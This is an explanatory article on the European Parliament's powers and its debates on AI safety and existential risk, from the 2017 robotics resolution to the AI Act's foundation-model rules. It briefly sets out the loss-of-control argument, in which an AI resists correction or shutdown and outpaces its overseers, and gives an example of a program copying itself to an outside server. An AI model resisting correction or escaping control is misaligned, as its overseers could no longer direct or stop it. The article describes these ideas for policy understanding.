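# The European Parliament and the debate on AI safety and existential risk

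## What powers does the European Parliament have over AI, and what is existential risk?

The European Parliament is the directly elected institution of the European Union (EU). Its 720 members, or MEPs, sit in cross-national political groups such as the European People's Party (EPP) and the Socialists and Democrats, and they make EU law jointly with the governments of the member states. Since 2016, MEPs have discussed whether very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. The risk of extinction, or of humanity permanently losing power over its own future, is called existential risk. The EU's treaties give Parliament a say over almost every EU law but, with few exceptions, no right to propose one, so it cannot address this risk quite as a national legislature would.

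### Who proposes, who adopts and who enforces

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and monitors how they are applied. One of its departments, the AI Office, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into many products. The AI Act, which dates from 2024, is the EU's main law on AI. Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments meet, each examine the Commission's proposals and may amend them. A proposal becomes law only if both agree on the same text, as the Council explains in *The ordinary legislative procedure*. This procedure covers the vast majority of EU policy areas, but Parliament gives only an opinion on some subjects, including taxation and competition.

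Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union slightly loosens the Commission's monopoly on proposing laws. Parliament may "request the Commission to submit any appropriate proposal", and the Commission must give its reasons if it declines (EUR-Lex, *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, 2016). The request needs a majority of all MEPs, currently 361 votes. Parliament cannot compel the Commission to act, and if the Commission does act, it need not adopt Parliament's wording (EU Monitor, *Own-initiative procedure (INI)*). Parliament can initiate some rules itself, but none of them concern AI. They cover its own composition, the election and duties of its members, its committees of inquiry and the European Ombudsman, according to a fact sheet on its powers (European Parliament, 2026).

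MEPs have long wanted more power over legislation. In June 2022 they voted by 420 to 117, with 35 abstentions, for a direct right to initiate laws. According to the European Parliament's *Time for Parliament to have a direct right of legislative initiative*, they complained that the Commission had mostly failed to respond appropriately when Parliament proposed legislation. Paulo Rangel, the MEP who drafted the report behind that vote, had earlier sounded more satisfied. Bion's *Paulo Rangel calls for a direct right of initiative for European Parliament* reports that he credited the Commission under Ursula von der Leyen with almost always reacting in good time to Article 225 requests, including one on AI. Both judgements can be true, because the Commission can reply on time without proposing a bill, or propose a different bill from the one Parliament wanted.

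Under the revised Framework Agreement between the two institutions, which the European Parliament (2026) approved on 11 March, the Commission must answer an Article 225 request within three months. It must then present a proposal within a year, include one in the following year's Work Programme (its annual list of planned initiatives), or give Parliament detailed reasons for doing neither. Sven Simon, the EPP member who negotiated the text for Parliament, spoke of a "de facto right of initiative" in the European Parliament's *A new agreement for relations between Parliament and the Commission*, but added that the agreement does not fix the shortcomings of the treaties. His phrase overstates Parliament's power, because the Commission can still refuse a request if it answers on time and explains its reasons in detail. The presidents of the two institutions signed the agreement on 28 April 2026,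 and it takes effect on publication in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *Commission and European Parliament sign agreement fostering closer partnership* (2026).

### One bill, from proposal to law

Suppose the Commission is considering a law that would require developers to test, before release, whether an AI model could evade attempts to shut it down. Its officials first draft the text and, usually, an impact assessment, which compares several options, including doing nothing. This is the earliest stage at which scientists, companies and campaign groups can make their case, and they make it to the Commission. If they persuade the officials to include a provision, opponents must then assemble a majority to remove it.

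The bill next goes to the parliamentary committee responsible for its subject. The political groups' coordinators there divide files among the groups, and the group that receives this one names a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts Parliament's position and speaks for it. Every other group may appoint a shadow rapporteur, who follows the file, coordinates that group's amendments and represents it in later negotiations. The European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* describes these roles in detail. Lobbyists of every kind concentrate on these few people because a rapporteur and perhaps seven shadows handle the text on behalf of 720 members. An outsider cannot table an amendment but can write one and offer it to an MEP. Other committees may give opinions on the bill, so anyone the lead committee has turned away can try them instead.

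The committee then votes on its report and decides whether to open talks with the Council. It announces that decision in plenary, the sitting of all MEPs. If a tenth of the members, or groups of that size, ask for a vote, the plenary can overrule the committee, and the whole house can then amend the report. This gives an argument that lost in committee a second chance, but a slim one. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts 187 committee mandates for first-reading negotiations between 2019 and 2024. MEPs challenged 20 of them in plenary and lost every time. Another 93 mandates did come from plenary votes, so the plenary still matters, but outsiders who want to change a report usually need to make their case before the committee votes.

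Negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final wording in trilogues, informal three-way meetings that the treaties do not mention. The rapporteur leads Parliament's team, the committee chair or a vice-chair presides over it, and the shadow rapporteurs may take part. The negotiators work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the compromise. Staff deal with the more technical matters in separate meetings, but Del Monte observes that the line between technical and political questions is not always clear. It can be very unclear in a law on AI, where a definition that looks technical may decide which companies have any duties.

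Parliament's committees normally meet in public, while trilogues take place behind closed doors. The negotiators must report back to the committee after each meeting, but an EU court found in case T-540/15 that uneven minutes and patchy disclosure left the process short of transparency. The court also noted that Parliament itself regards trilogues as "decisive phases of the legislative process". Outsiders have no seat and no agenda at this stage, so they depend on insiders, such as a shadow rapporteur who passes on what the Council wants, a national ministry or a Commission official. This favours organisations with staff in Brussels and contacts in several capitals. Because much of the bargaining happens in trilogues, the incomplete record also makes it hard to establish later who influenced the result.

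Once the negotiators have a deal, the committee approves or rejects it in a single vote, and the plenary and the Council must then approve it. MEPs can still propose changes in plenary, but any change that passed would send the text back to the Council. Most laws are adopted at this stage, which the treaty calls the first reading. By Del Monte's figures, 86 per cent of those that Parliament handled between 2019 and 2024 were, and 89 per cent in the five years before. The treaty provides for a second reading, at which Parliament needs 361 votes to amend or reject the Council's position, and a third, in which a joint committee seeks a compromise. No bill reached the third reading in the 2019–2024 term.

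The Commission can also end the legislative process by withdrawing its proposal, as it did with a 2022 proposal on liability for harm from AI. Under the revised Framework Agreement, if Parliament has already taken a position at first reading, the Commission must explain its reasons in good time before withdrawing.

### What Parliament can do without a bill

Most parliamentary activity on existential risk is not tied to a bill. MEPs ask questions, hold debates, invite speakers and pass resolutions, and news reports do not always make clear how much legal force these acts have. *The European Parliament's oversight powers* (Pichon and Rasmussen, 2025) lists ten tools for scrutinising the Commission alone. The table sets out those that matter for AI, along with a few that serve other purposes.

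| Instrument | What Parliament does with it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Own-initiative resolution | States a position or asks the Commission to act | Not binding; the revised Framework Agreement requires a written answer to specific requests within three months |
| Written and oral questions | Individual MEPs or groups of them ask for facts or for a position | The Commission must reply; the reply changes no law |
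| Committee hearing | Hears experts, companies or officials in public | None |
| Plenary debate | Puts views on the record and can call for a particular commissioner | None |
| Budget | Adopts the yearly budget with the Council, consents to the multiannual one and passes judgement on past spending | Binding |
| Objection to a delegated act | Blocks detailed rules that the Commission has made under powers in an existing law | Binding |
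| Special committee or committee of inquiry | Studies a broad topic, or investigates alleged breaches and maladministration in applying EU law | Findings not binding |
| Motion of censure | Dismisses the entire Commission | Binding, with two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all MEPs |
| Court action | Asks the Court of Justice to annul an act or to find a failure to act | The judgment binds |
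| Consent to international agreements | Approves or refuses most treaties that the EU concludes | Binding |

Own-initiative resolutions and Article 225 requests are easy to confuse because a committee can start either one unprompted and both can call for legislation. A resolution passes with a simple majority and obliges the Commission only to respond. Drachenberg and Bącal (2024) describe resolutions as an essential way for Parliament to express its views and scrutinise other institutions, which is also roughly the limit of what resolutions can do.

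Parliament's binding powers also have limits. It has tried several times to remove a Commission but has never succeeded, and it is unlikely to dismiss 27 commissioners over a dispute about AI models. Its budget powers are more practical because the EU budget pays for the officials who enforce the AI Act, though Parliament has to agree that budget with the Council. Its right to object to delegated acts applies directly to AI, because the AI Act leaves some of its details to them. Other details are left to implementing acts, a second type of Commission rule, which Parliament cannot veto. Pichon and Rasmussen note that the boundary between the two types remains controversial. A lawyer's choice between them while a law is being negotiated can therefore determine whether MEPs can veto a rule years later.

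Parliament has the least power in an emergency. Article 122 of the same treaty allows the Council to adopt exceptional measures on a proposal from the Commission, without a vote in Parliament. The revised Framework Agreement requires the Commission to promptly justify its use of that article, and Parliament can ask for a report three months after the measure takes effect.

Any EU citizen may petition Parliament. People in several countries can also jointly ask the Commission to propose a law through a European citizens' initiative, and Parliament organises hearings for the backers of successful initiatives.

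### The committees that deal with AI

No single committee is responsible for AI. The Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection handles rules for products and services, and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs handles surveillance, policing and personal data. These two committees shared the lead on the AI Act. The Committee on Legal Affairs covers liability and copyright, while the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy covers research funding, computing capacity and much of cybersecurity. The Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, known as STOA after an older name, consists of MEPs from several committees. It commissions studies and holds workshops but plays no part in amending laws. Speakers on long-term risk have found it a natural venue, but even if they convince a STOA audience, their arguments must still reach a committee that is working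 on a bill.

The choice of committee affects how MEPs see AI. A consumer committee will ask about products, a civil liberties committee about citizens, and an industry committee about European companies. No committee is responsible for extinction risk. A *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026), published on the Italian MEP Dario Tamburrano's website, calls on the leaders of Parliament's political groups to create a standing committee on AI and robotics, arguing that AI cuts across every policy area. Its arguments include an arms race in military AI and the danger that errors or cyberattacks lead to unintended escalation. A new committee would not help much with these military risks, because Parliament does not legislate on foreign and security policy. It may ask questions, make recommendations and expect governments to consult it.

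### AI safety, loss of control and existential risk

The word "safety" also causes misunderstandings. In EU product law, a safe machine or toy is one that does not injure its user. Researchers usually use "AI safety" more broadly, to mean making AI systems behave as people intend, testing them for dangerous abilities, and keeping them under human control as they become more capable.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It can be brief and may do no lasting damage, as when a program copies itself to an outside server and engineers find and delete it the next day. It would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent and extended to humanity as a whole. People might also deliberately use an AI system they control to cause such a catastrophe, for instance by designing a pathogen.

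Two other terms describe what AI can do rather than the harm it could cause. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people can do. There is no agreed test for AGI, so two experts may agree on what current systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task.

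The argument that superintelligence poses an existential risk begins with how AI is developed. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and training may produce a system that pursues aims they did not intend. A system can generally pursue any aim more effectively if it keeps running and has money and computers, so one that plans well may resist correction without malice. If it also outperforms its overseers, they may notice too late or be unable to intervene. Critics dispute different steps of this argument. Some doubt that present methods will ever produce such capable systems. Others doubt that trained systems pursue aims so consistently, or expect developers to encounter the problem first in weaker systems and solve it there. Some also object that, whether or not the argument is correct, attention to a hypothetical disaster may draw effort away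 from people whom AI harms today.

EU law more often addresses those present harms. Examples include a recruitment program that ranks women below equally qualified men, a camera network that identifies passers-by, and a car whose software fails to brake. In each case, a victim can complain and an authority can examine what happened. A court can award damages, and a manufacturer can recall the product. Legislators can also count past cases and estimate how many a new rule would prevent.

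Almost none of this applies to existential risk. Nobody could sue afterwards, so the prospect of damages deters little, and there are no earlier cases to count. The danger may also arise during training or internal use, whereas product law mostly applies when a product comes onto the market. Only precautions can help, and legislators have to choose them based on contested forecasts. The AI Act partly addresses this with separate duties on "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that can arise from the most capable general-purpose models.

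But the same legal rule can address both kinds of concern. Testing before release, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents are sensible precautions against both a biased recruitment tool and a model that evades shutdown. An MEP who thinks talk of extinction is absurd may still vote for all three, so votes for such rules are poor evidence of what MEPs believe about existential risk.

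## How did Parliament discuss superhuman AI before ChatGPT?

The European Parliament's documents mention existential risk as early as 2016, in a draft report about who should pay when a robot causes damage. The rapporteur was Mady Delvaux, a Socialists and Democrats MEP from Luxembourg who sat on the Committee on Legal Affairs. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022. When MEPs first wrote about superhuman AI, they mostly had self-driving cars, drones and care robots in mind.

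### The 2017 resolution on robotics

Delvaux's draft of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, dated 31 May 2016, was an Article 225 request for a directive, an EU law that member states turn into national law. In the recitals, the opening clauses where MEPs give their reasons, she warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people failed to prepare, she wrote, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps its capacity "to ensure the survival of the species".

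Little else in Delvaux's draft dealt with the danger described in her recital. She asked the Commission to legislate on legal questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, and to update the rules later if robots became more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict at the time. The danger lay mostly beyond that period. The closest she came to proposing a safeguard was in an annexed charter, where she asked designers to fit robots with "kill switches" and engineers to make a robot's actions reversible.

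Other MEPs proposed four changes to the recital, and Delvaux proposed one herself. All five are in the European Parliament's list of committee amendments of 26 October 2016.

| Version | When AI might surpass human intellect | Warning about control and survival |
|---|---|---|
| Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | Within a few decades | Included |
| Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg | Entire recital deleted | Deleted |
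| Axel Voss | Within a few decades | Deleted |
| Angel Dzhambazki | Within a few decades | Kept, but as a challenge "at some future point" if nobody monitors AI closely |
| Notis Marias | Within a few decades, and only "to some degree" | Kept |
| Delvaux's own amendment | In a long-term perspective | Kept |
| Committee report and final resolution, 2017 | In the long term | Deleted |

The final wording looks like a compromise, combining Delvaux's longer time frame with the cut that Voss, a German EPP member, had proposed. No MEP gave a written reason for any of the five amendments, so Schaake and her two liberal colleagues may have found the danger fanciful, or merely out of place in a text on liability. The committee's other edits do show some concern for industry. It twice inserted a warning against stifling innovation, and it only asked the Commission to consider the European agency for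 robotics and AI that Delvaux had called for.

The committee made the cut when it voted on 12 January 2017. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), dated 27 January, already has the shortened sentence. The plenary later removed a different recital, on lost jobs and a possible tax on robots' work, but left this one unchanged. The change was easy to miss from outside Parliament, and on 24 January the blog Future Timeline (2017) was still quoting the draft's warning, which the committee had dropped twelve days earlier.

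The committee deleted the draft's most dramatic reason for keeping control of AI, but in two other places it moved towards the concerns of people who worry about advanced AI. It added a general demand for human control, which Delvaux's draft had lacked, and called it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". The draft had also asked for research programmes with a short-term check on their results, whereas the new version asked the Commission and member states to stimulate research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities".

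Parliament adopted the text on 16 February 2017 as *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Parliament's records give different vote counts. A summary in its Legislative Observatory, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, while on the day of the vote its press service announced 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. Both counts exceed the 376 votes that an Article 225 request needed in the 751-seat Parliament of the time.

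Most people took more notice of the text's proposal on the legal status of robots than of superhuman AI. Delvaux had suggested that the Commission consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", with their own legal status and a duty to make good any damage they caused. Euronews (2017) reported this idea along with the kill switch, and listed the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics among the proposed principles. According to *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Kalogeraki, 2017), Delvaux felt it necessary to explain in the plenary debate that robots are not human beings and that nobody proposed to treat them as such. MEPs otherwise stressed jobs and liability.

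### Is it rational to be optimistic about AI?

Eight months later, on 19 October 2017, Parliament's science and technology panel, STOA, held a workshop in Brussels on whether optimism about AI is rational. María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish liberal MEP, requested and led the event. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker opened with a lecture, and four speakers responded: the computer scientist Peter Bentley, the policy researcher Miles Brundage, the statistician Olle Häggström and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. All four then wrote up their views for *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, which the European Parliamentary Research Service published on 26 March 2018.

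According to STOA's (2018) summary, Pinker argued from history that human life is getting better despite the problems that remain, and that there is good reason to expect this to continue. Such a trend is evidence about hazards that societies have learned to manage, such as disease, but it is much weaker evidence about a technology with no precedent, because a record of past recoveries cannot include a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. Häggström recalled in his essay that Pinker had also favoured keeping quiet about the subject, because people already had nuclear war and climate change to worry about and a further threat might make them give up. Häggström doubted that this justified silence. Pinker's concern about how the public would react also has no bearing on how large the risk is.

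According to STOA (2017), Bentley told the workshop that AI was good at specific tasks but would never have the general intelligence needed to threaten humanity. His essay, which also appeared in Spanish in Bentley, Brundage and colleagues' *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (2018), set out three "laws" of AI against what he considered common myths. The first is that intelligence grows only in response to challenges. A police system that reads number plates, for example, will not become cleverer by rewriting itself, because its work demands nothing more. The second is that even a trillion simulated neurons achieve nothing unless someone organises them properly, and that each kind of problem needs its own design. The third is that every gain in intelligence needs thorough testing, which slows progress. Bentley added that even a superintelligent AI would have no evident wish to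 hurt people, and that developers would shape it to human needs, much as people have bred cats and dogs.

These laws are a reason to doubt that an AI could become superintelligent by accident. They are a much weaker reason to doubt that companies could build one, because companies spend heavily to make AI more intelligent and deliberately supply the challenges, structures and tests. A system can also generate some challenges itself. The day before the workshop, DeepMind had published AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against ever stronger versions of itself. This weakened Bentley's claim that people must keep setting the problems, but did not refute it, because Go is a single game with fixed rules. Models that handle many different tasks have since become ordinary products, which is evidence against his picture of AI as a collection of narrow tools but does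 not settle whether such models could threaten humanity.

Häggström made the now-standard argument that an AI could resist correction without malice. He held that even an extremely intelligent machine could pursue almost any goal, including a trivial one. Bentley's reply about cats and dogs does not address this argument. Bentley assumed, but needed to show, that developers can reliably give a machine the aims they intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Häggström thought that nobody yet knew how to do this. He still accepted the word "optimism" in a restricted sense. To him, a rational optimist estimates the dangers as accurately as possible and then acts on the assumption that people's choices affect the outcome.

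Brundage, who called himself a conditional optimist, took a similar but more hopeful position. He argued that AI could help people solve complex problems and live better, provided that they dealt with its risks, including a great many possible malicious uses. He and Häggström disagreed mainly about emphasis, since both thought a good outcome depended on work that people had yet to do. They largely left it to others to say who would make sure that work was done.

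In *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, Metzinger (2018) called on political institutions to adopt a "minimal, but sufficient set of ethical and legal constraints" and to keep revising it. He believed time was running out to do so. He recommended that the EU draw up its own charter and then work towards a global one. He feared that developers would move to countries with lower standards and that states would enter an AI arms race. He also wanted the EU to ban research that might create conscious machines, because they might suffer. His proposals gave legislators more to act on than anything else in the collection, but few of them dealt with an AI that escapes human control.

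Giménez Barbat's foreword favoured Bentley's view. She told her fellow politicians not to legislate on problems that do not exist, and gave the fear of a hostile superintelligence as an example of humanity's inherited pessimism. The introduction, by Philip Boucher of Parliament's research service, was more even-handed. He thought that any single rational position would have to be subtler than either unrestrained optimism or paralysing fear. A year later, however, Boucher's *Why artificial intelligence matters* (2019) described self-replicating robots with extreme consequences for humanity as "a speculated and unlikely future", perhaps centuries away, and contrasted them with tools that already help to diagnose cancer. His *Artificial intelligence* (2020), a long study for STOA, still covered speculative techniques alongside current ones. Parliament's researchers continued to discuss superhuman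 AI, but treated it as remote from the AI they expected MEPs to regulate.

### The ethics resolution and the AIDA committee

On 20 October 2020 MEPs voted by 559 to 44, with 88 abstentions, for a second Article 225 request, this time on the ethics of AI. Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish member of the Socialists and Democrats, wrote the request, which included a complete draft regulation. Under the draft, developers of high-risk AI would have to guarantee full human oversight at any time, and people would have to be able to regain full control when necessary, including by altering or halting the system. MEPs adopted a separate request on liability, written by Voss, on the same day.

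As written, that is close to what a researcher worried about loss of control might request. But MEPs justified it by human dignity, fundamental rights and safety, and they defined high risk by the sector where people use a system and the harm it might do there. The rules could cover a hospital's diagnostic program, but they were poorly suited to a powerful model still inside a laboratory. The draft regulation also assumed that a developer can build a working means of regaining control. That assumption was reasonable for the systems MEPs had in mind, but Häggström worried that it might fail for far more capable ones.

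In June 2020 Parliament had also set up a 33-member special committee on artificial intelligence in a digital age (AIDA). Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, chaired it, and Voss became its rapporteur. On 3 May 2022 the plenary adopted the committee's final report by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions.

The report by Voss's committee, unlike the 2017 resolution, explicitly mentioned superhuman AI. The committee's members wrote that many fears about AI rest on hypothetical concepts such as general AI, artificial superintelligence and the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. They acknowledged that such AI might in theory outsmart people in many fields, but reported doubts about whether current technologies and the laws of science allow it. They argued that legislators should address harm that had already occurred, such as discrimination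 by race or sex. They considered most AI systems then in use almost or entirely free of risk and wanted public debate to focus on how AI could complement people. Much of the report concerns the EU's economic position and the worry that Europe was falling behind the United States and China.

The passage on superintelligence is closer to a dismissal than a finding. The members argued that present harms should come first because people were already suffering them. They did not estimate when more capable AI might arrive or say what Parliament should do if the doubters were wrong. A large majority voted for the report, so most MEPs had now endorsed this scepticism, although those who supported the report for its economic proposals may have paid little attention to one paragraph.

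None of these texts was binding, and when OpenAI released ChatGPT almost seven months later, no EU law contained a provision written for superhuman AI. The procedure file on Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's work, shows that the Commission replied to the 2017 request, but the Commission never proposed the robotics directive MEPs had asked for. Its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which was not yet law when ChatGPT was released, did require human oversight of high-risk systems, including a way to stop them. This requirement resembles the ethics resolution, but the resemblance alone does not prove that the Commission took the idea from Parliament.

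## How did duties for the most powerful AI models get into the AI Act?

When the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, it included no rules for general-purpose models. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose. A program for screening job applicants counted as high-risk, because unfair hiring can do serious harm, and its provider would have to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. A large language model could screen applicants, translate contracts or write poems, but its developer intended no particular use, so the proposal gave that developer no duties. This gap was already visible, because OpenAI had advertised access to its language model GPT-3 in 2020 as a "general-purpose" interface, according to Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*, a history of these provisions by a think tank that supports open-source AI. By 2024 the law had special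 duties for developers of the most powerful models, and a recital on models that copy themselves.

### 2021 and 2022: systems without a purpose

Slovenia held the Council's six-month rotating presidency in late 2021, which put it in charge of drafting the Council's compromise texts. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November, turned the gap into an explicit exemption by adding an Article 52a on general-purpose systems. Selling or using one "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the law. A company that put such a system to a high-risk use, or built it into a high-risk product, would count as the provider and take on all the duties.

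Lilian Edwards, a law professor writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, objected that Slovenia's text put the duties on the wrong company. Open Future quotes her argument that a firm at the end of the supply chain almost certainly cannot inspect the training data or make the original developer change anything. Suppliers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft can do both, but the text released them from responsibility.

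Parliament was slow to take up general-purpose AI. Its two rapporteurs, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the chair of the AIDA committee, proposed no amendments on it in their first draft report. Soon afterwards, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, argued in a position paper that developers can apply general-purpose software to new areas much faster than the EU can pass laws. The institute therefore wanted the AI Act to cover such software by default and the software's creators to share responsibility for safety.

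France, which took over the presidency in January 2022, reversed Slovenia's approach on 13 May. Its text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Article 52a and added Articles 4a to 4c. Under the new text, a developer whose general-purpose system might be put to a high-risk use would have to manage risks, control the quality of its data, document the system, write instructions and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. France left out Article 14, which requires human oversight, so even this stricter text had little to do with keeping control of a powerful system. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt.

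Larger developers could avoid the new duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions. But they had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion would not hold if they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Almost every developer of a language model has such reasons, so few of them could probably have used the exemption.

The Czech presidency kept the French approach at first, but later in 2022 it dropped the direct duties. Instead, the Commission would specify in implementing acts, after a detailed impact assessment, how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. The Council unanimously adopted this version on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

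By then the Council had received advice from many sides, much of which Open Future has collected:

| Who | What they asked for |
|---|---|
| Ten European software associations, in a letter that the Business Software Alliance published | Leave general-purpose AI out of the law; covering it would stifle innovation and hurt open-source developers |
| The US government | No risk-management duties for all developers, who may know little about how customers use their systems |
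| Alex Engler and Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies | A voluntary code of conduct, and an exemption for open-source AI |
| The Mozilla Foundation | Proportionate duties, with an exemption for non-commercial open-source models that come with enough information |
| Ten civil society groups, including Access Now and European Digital Rights, in a letter that the Future of Life Institute published | Duties for developers before release, because one flaw in a model can spread to hundreds of applications |

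Between them, the US government and Edwards pointed out that developers do not know how customers will use their models and that customers do not know how the models were made. The final law deals with this by requiring developers to pass on documentation. None of the passages Open Future quotes mentions extinction or loss of control. Even the Future of Life Institute, whose main concern is catastrophic risk, argued about who in a supply chain should answer for defects. That was a sensible way to approach officials drafting a product law, but it makes the Council's 2022 text weak evidence that governments had accepted the institute's wider worries.

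### The letter from twelve MEPs

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. The signatories asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, and called for independent audits, oversight of large computing facilities and liability for harm from AI. TNW reported that more than 26,000 people had signed by mid-April, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, researchers at DeepMind and Elon Musk.

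On 17 April twelve MEPs working on the AI Act replied with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. Benifei and Tudorache signed first, followed by eight shadow rapporteurs and two MEPs who had drafted the opinions of other committees. They came from five of the seven political groups, all except The Left and the far-right Identity and Democracy group. One of them was Axel Voss, who in 2017 had proposed cutting the warning about human survival. He may not have changed his mind, because the MEPs did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

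The MEPs agreed with what they called the pause letter's core message, that the rapid evolution of AI needed "significant political attention". Like the letter, they focused on powerful AI systems. The AI Act had until then been about what people do with AI, but the MEPs now also wanted preliminary rules for the "development and deployment" of powerful general-purpose systems. In a milder version of the concern about loss of control, they feared that inaction would widen the gap between the development of AI and people's ability to steer it, and urged laboratories to "maintain control over the evolution of the artificial intelligence they are building".

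The MEPs "took note" of the letter but did not endorse the pause. They disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements" without saying which. TNW quoted them as calling some statements "unnecessarily alarmist", but that phrase does not appear in their text. They were probably thinking of the passages on losing control of civilisation, but they may also have thought a moratorium unworkable. They asked for restraint only from "other countries, including non-democratic ones", and asked companies to be more responsible and open.

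The MEPs' best-known request was for Ursula von der Leyen and the US president, Joe Biden, to convene a global summit and agree on principles for the "development, control, and deployment" of very powerful AI. They wanted the Trade and Technology Council, an EU–US forum, to prepare the agenda. A summit did take place that November at Bletchley Park in England, but the British government convened it.

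The MEPs had more power over their promise about the law. They were determined to include in the AI Act "a set of rules specifically tailored to foundation models", the large models on which developers build many applications. As rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs, they would negotiate that text, and they were close to finishing it. TNW, citing Reuters, reported that the committee hoped to agree on a position by 26 April. In the letter, the MEPs were therefore telling the public and the other institutions what they already meant to do.

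Researchers also pressed MEPs to regulate general-purpose AI. A large group of AI researchers had signed a policy brief from the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, that opposed any exemption for it. Open Future reports that the signatories wanted regulation to start when companies choose their data and design, because otherwise developers could profit from an application while avoiding responsibility for it. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) links the MEPs' letter both to a call from AI experts to cover general-purpose AI and to the pause letter. It is unclear whether any of these appeals caused the MEPs to act, since ChatGPT had given them a separate reason to do so.

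### Parliament's rules for foundation models

Parliament kept the promise within two months, when MEPs adopted their negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers. They defined a foundation model as one whose developer trains it "on broad data at scale" and designs it to be general, so that others can adapt it to many tasks, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*.

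Under Parliament's new Article 28b, developers would have to meet their duties before putting a model on the market, regardless of how buyers intended to use it. They would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and involve independent experts in testing. They would also have to design models for corrigibility, meaning that people can correct them. This requirement was closer to safety researchers' concerns than anything in the Council's text, but it was a single word in a list, which would have left much open to interpretation.

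The duties applied to foundation models of every size, and Parliament did not exempt open-source models. The law firm Fieldfisher thought the duties extremely far-reaching and warned in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* that companies would probably have to withdraw models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 at once if the text were already law. A group of European business executives also appealed to the EU to revise the text and not hold back European AI.

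Parliament, Council and Commission began their trilogues on the evening after the vote. At the third meeting, on 2 and 3 October, the Commission proposed basic good practice for all foundation models and extra duties, such as outside audits, for those with significant impact. It was unclear which models would count as having significant impact. One source told the news service Contexte, in a report that Open Future reproduces, that "size could be a criterion".

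The Spanish presidency developed this idea in a note to the member states' ambassadors, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 17 October. It applied the extra duties to "very capable foundation models", which go beyond the state of the art and may not yet be fully understood. The presidency admitted that tools to predict or measure such capabilities did not exist. As a stand-in, it suggested training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The threshold would be the level expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025. A developer could argue that a model above the threshold did not belong in the category, and a new AI Office could add a model below it.

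Spain's October plan was the strictest version of the two-tier system. Before release, outside experts vetted by the AI Office would red-team a very capable model, attacking it to find its weaknesses, and the office would receive the results. Independent auditors would check compliance after release. If an investigation found serious problems, the office could take corrective action, "including suspension of the model as a last resort". The presidency also considered levies on developers to pay for the office's extra staff.

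Foundation models were one of several disputes at the time. Twelve human rights groups, including Amnesty International and Access Now, wrote to Benifei and Tudorache on 23 October, the day before the next trilogue. Their letter, *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), asked the rapporteurs to hold firm on face recognition, predictive policing and migration control, and did not mention foundation models. Parliament's negotiators therefore had to defend several demands at once, and groups that wanted strict rules did not all want the same ones.

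### France, Germany and Italy object

The technology industry was more united. In an October letter, Bitkom and Numeum (2023), the leading digital associations in Germany and France, urged the negotiators to keep the law's risk-based approach. Fifteen associations led by CCIA Europe, whose members include large technology companies, wanted rules only for high-risk applications of foundation models, not for the underlying technology.

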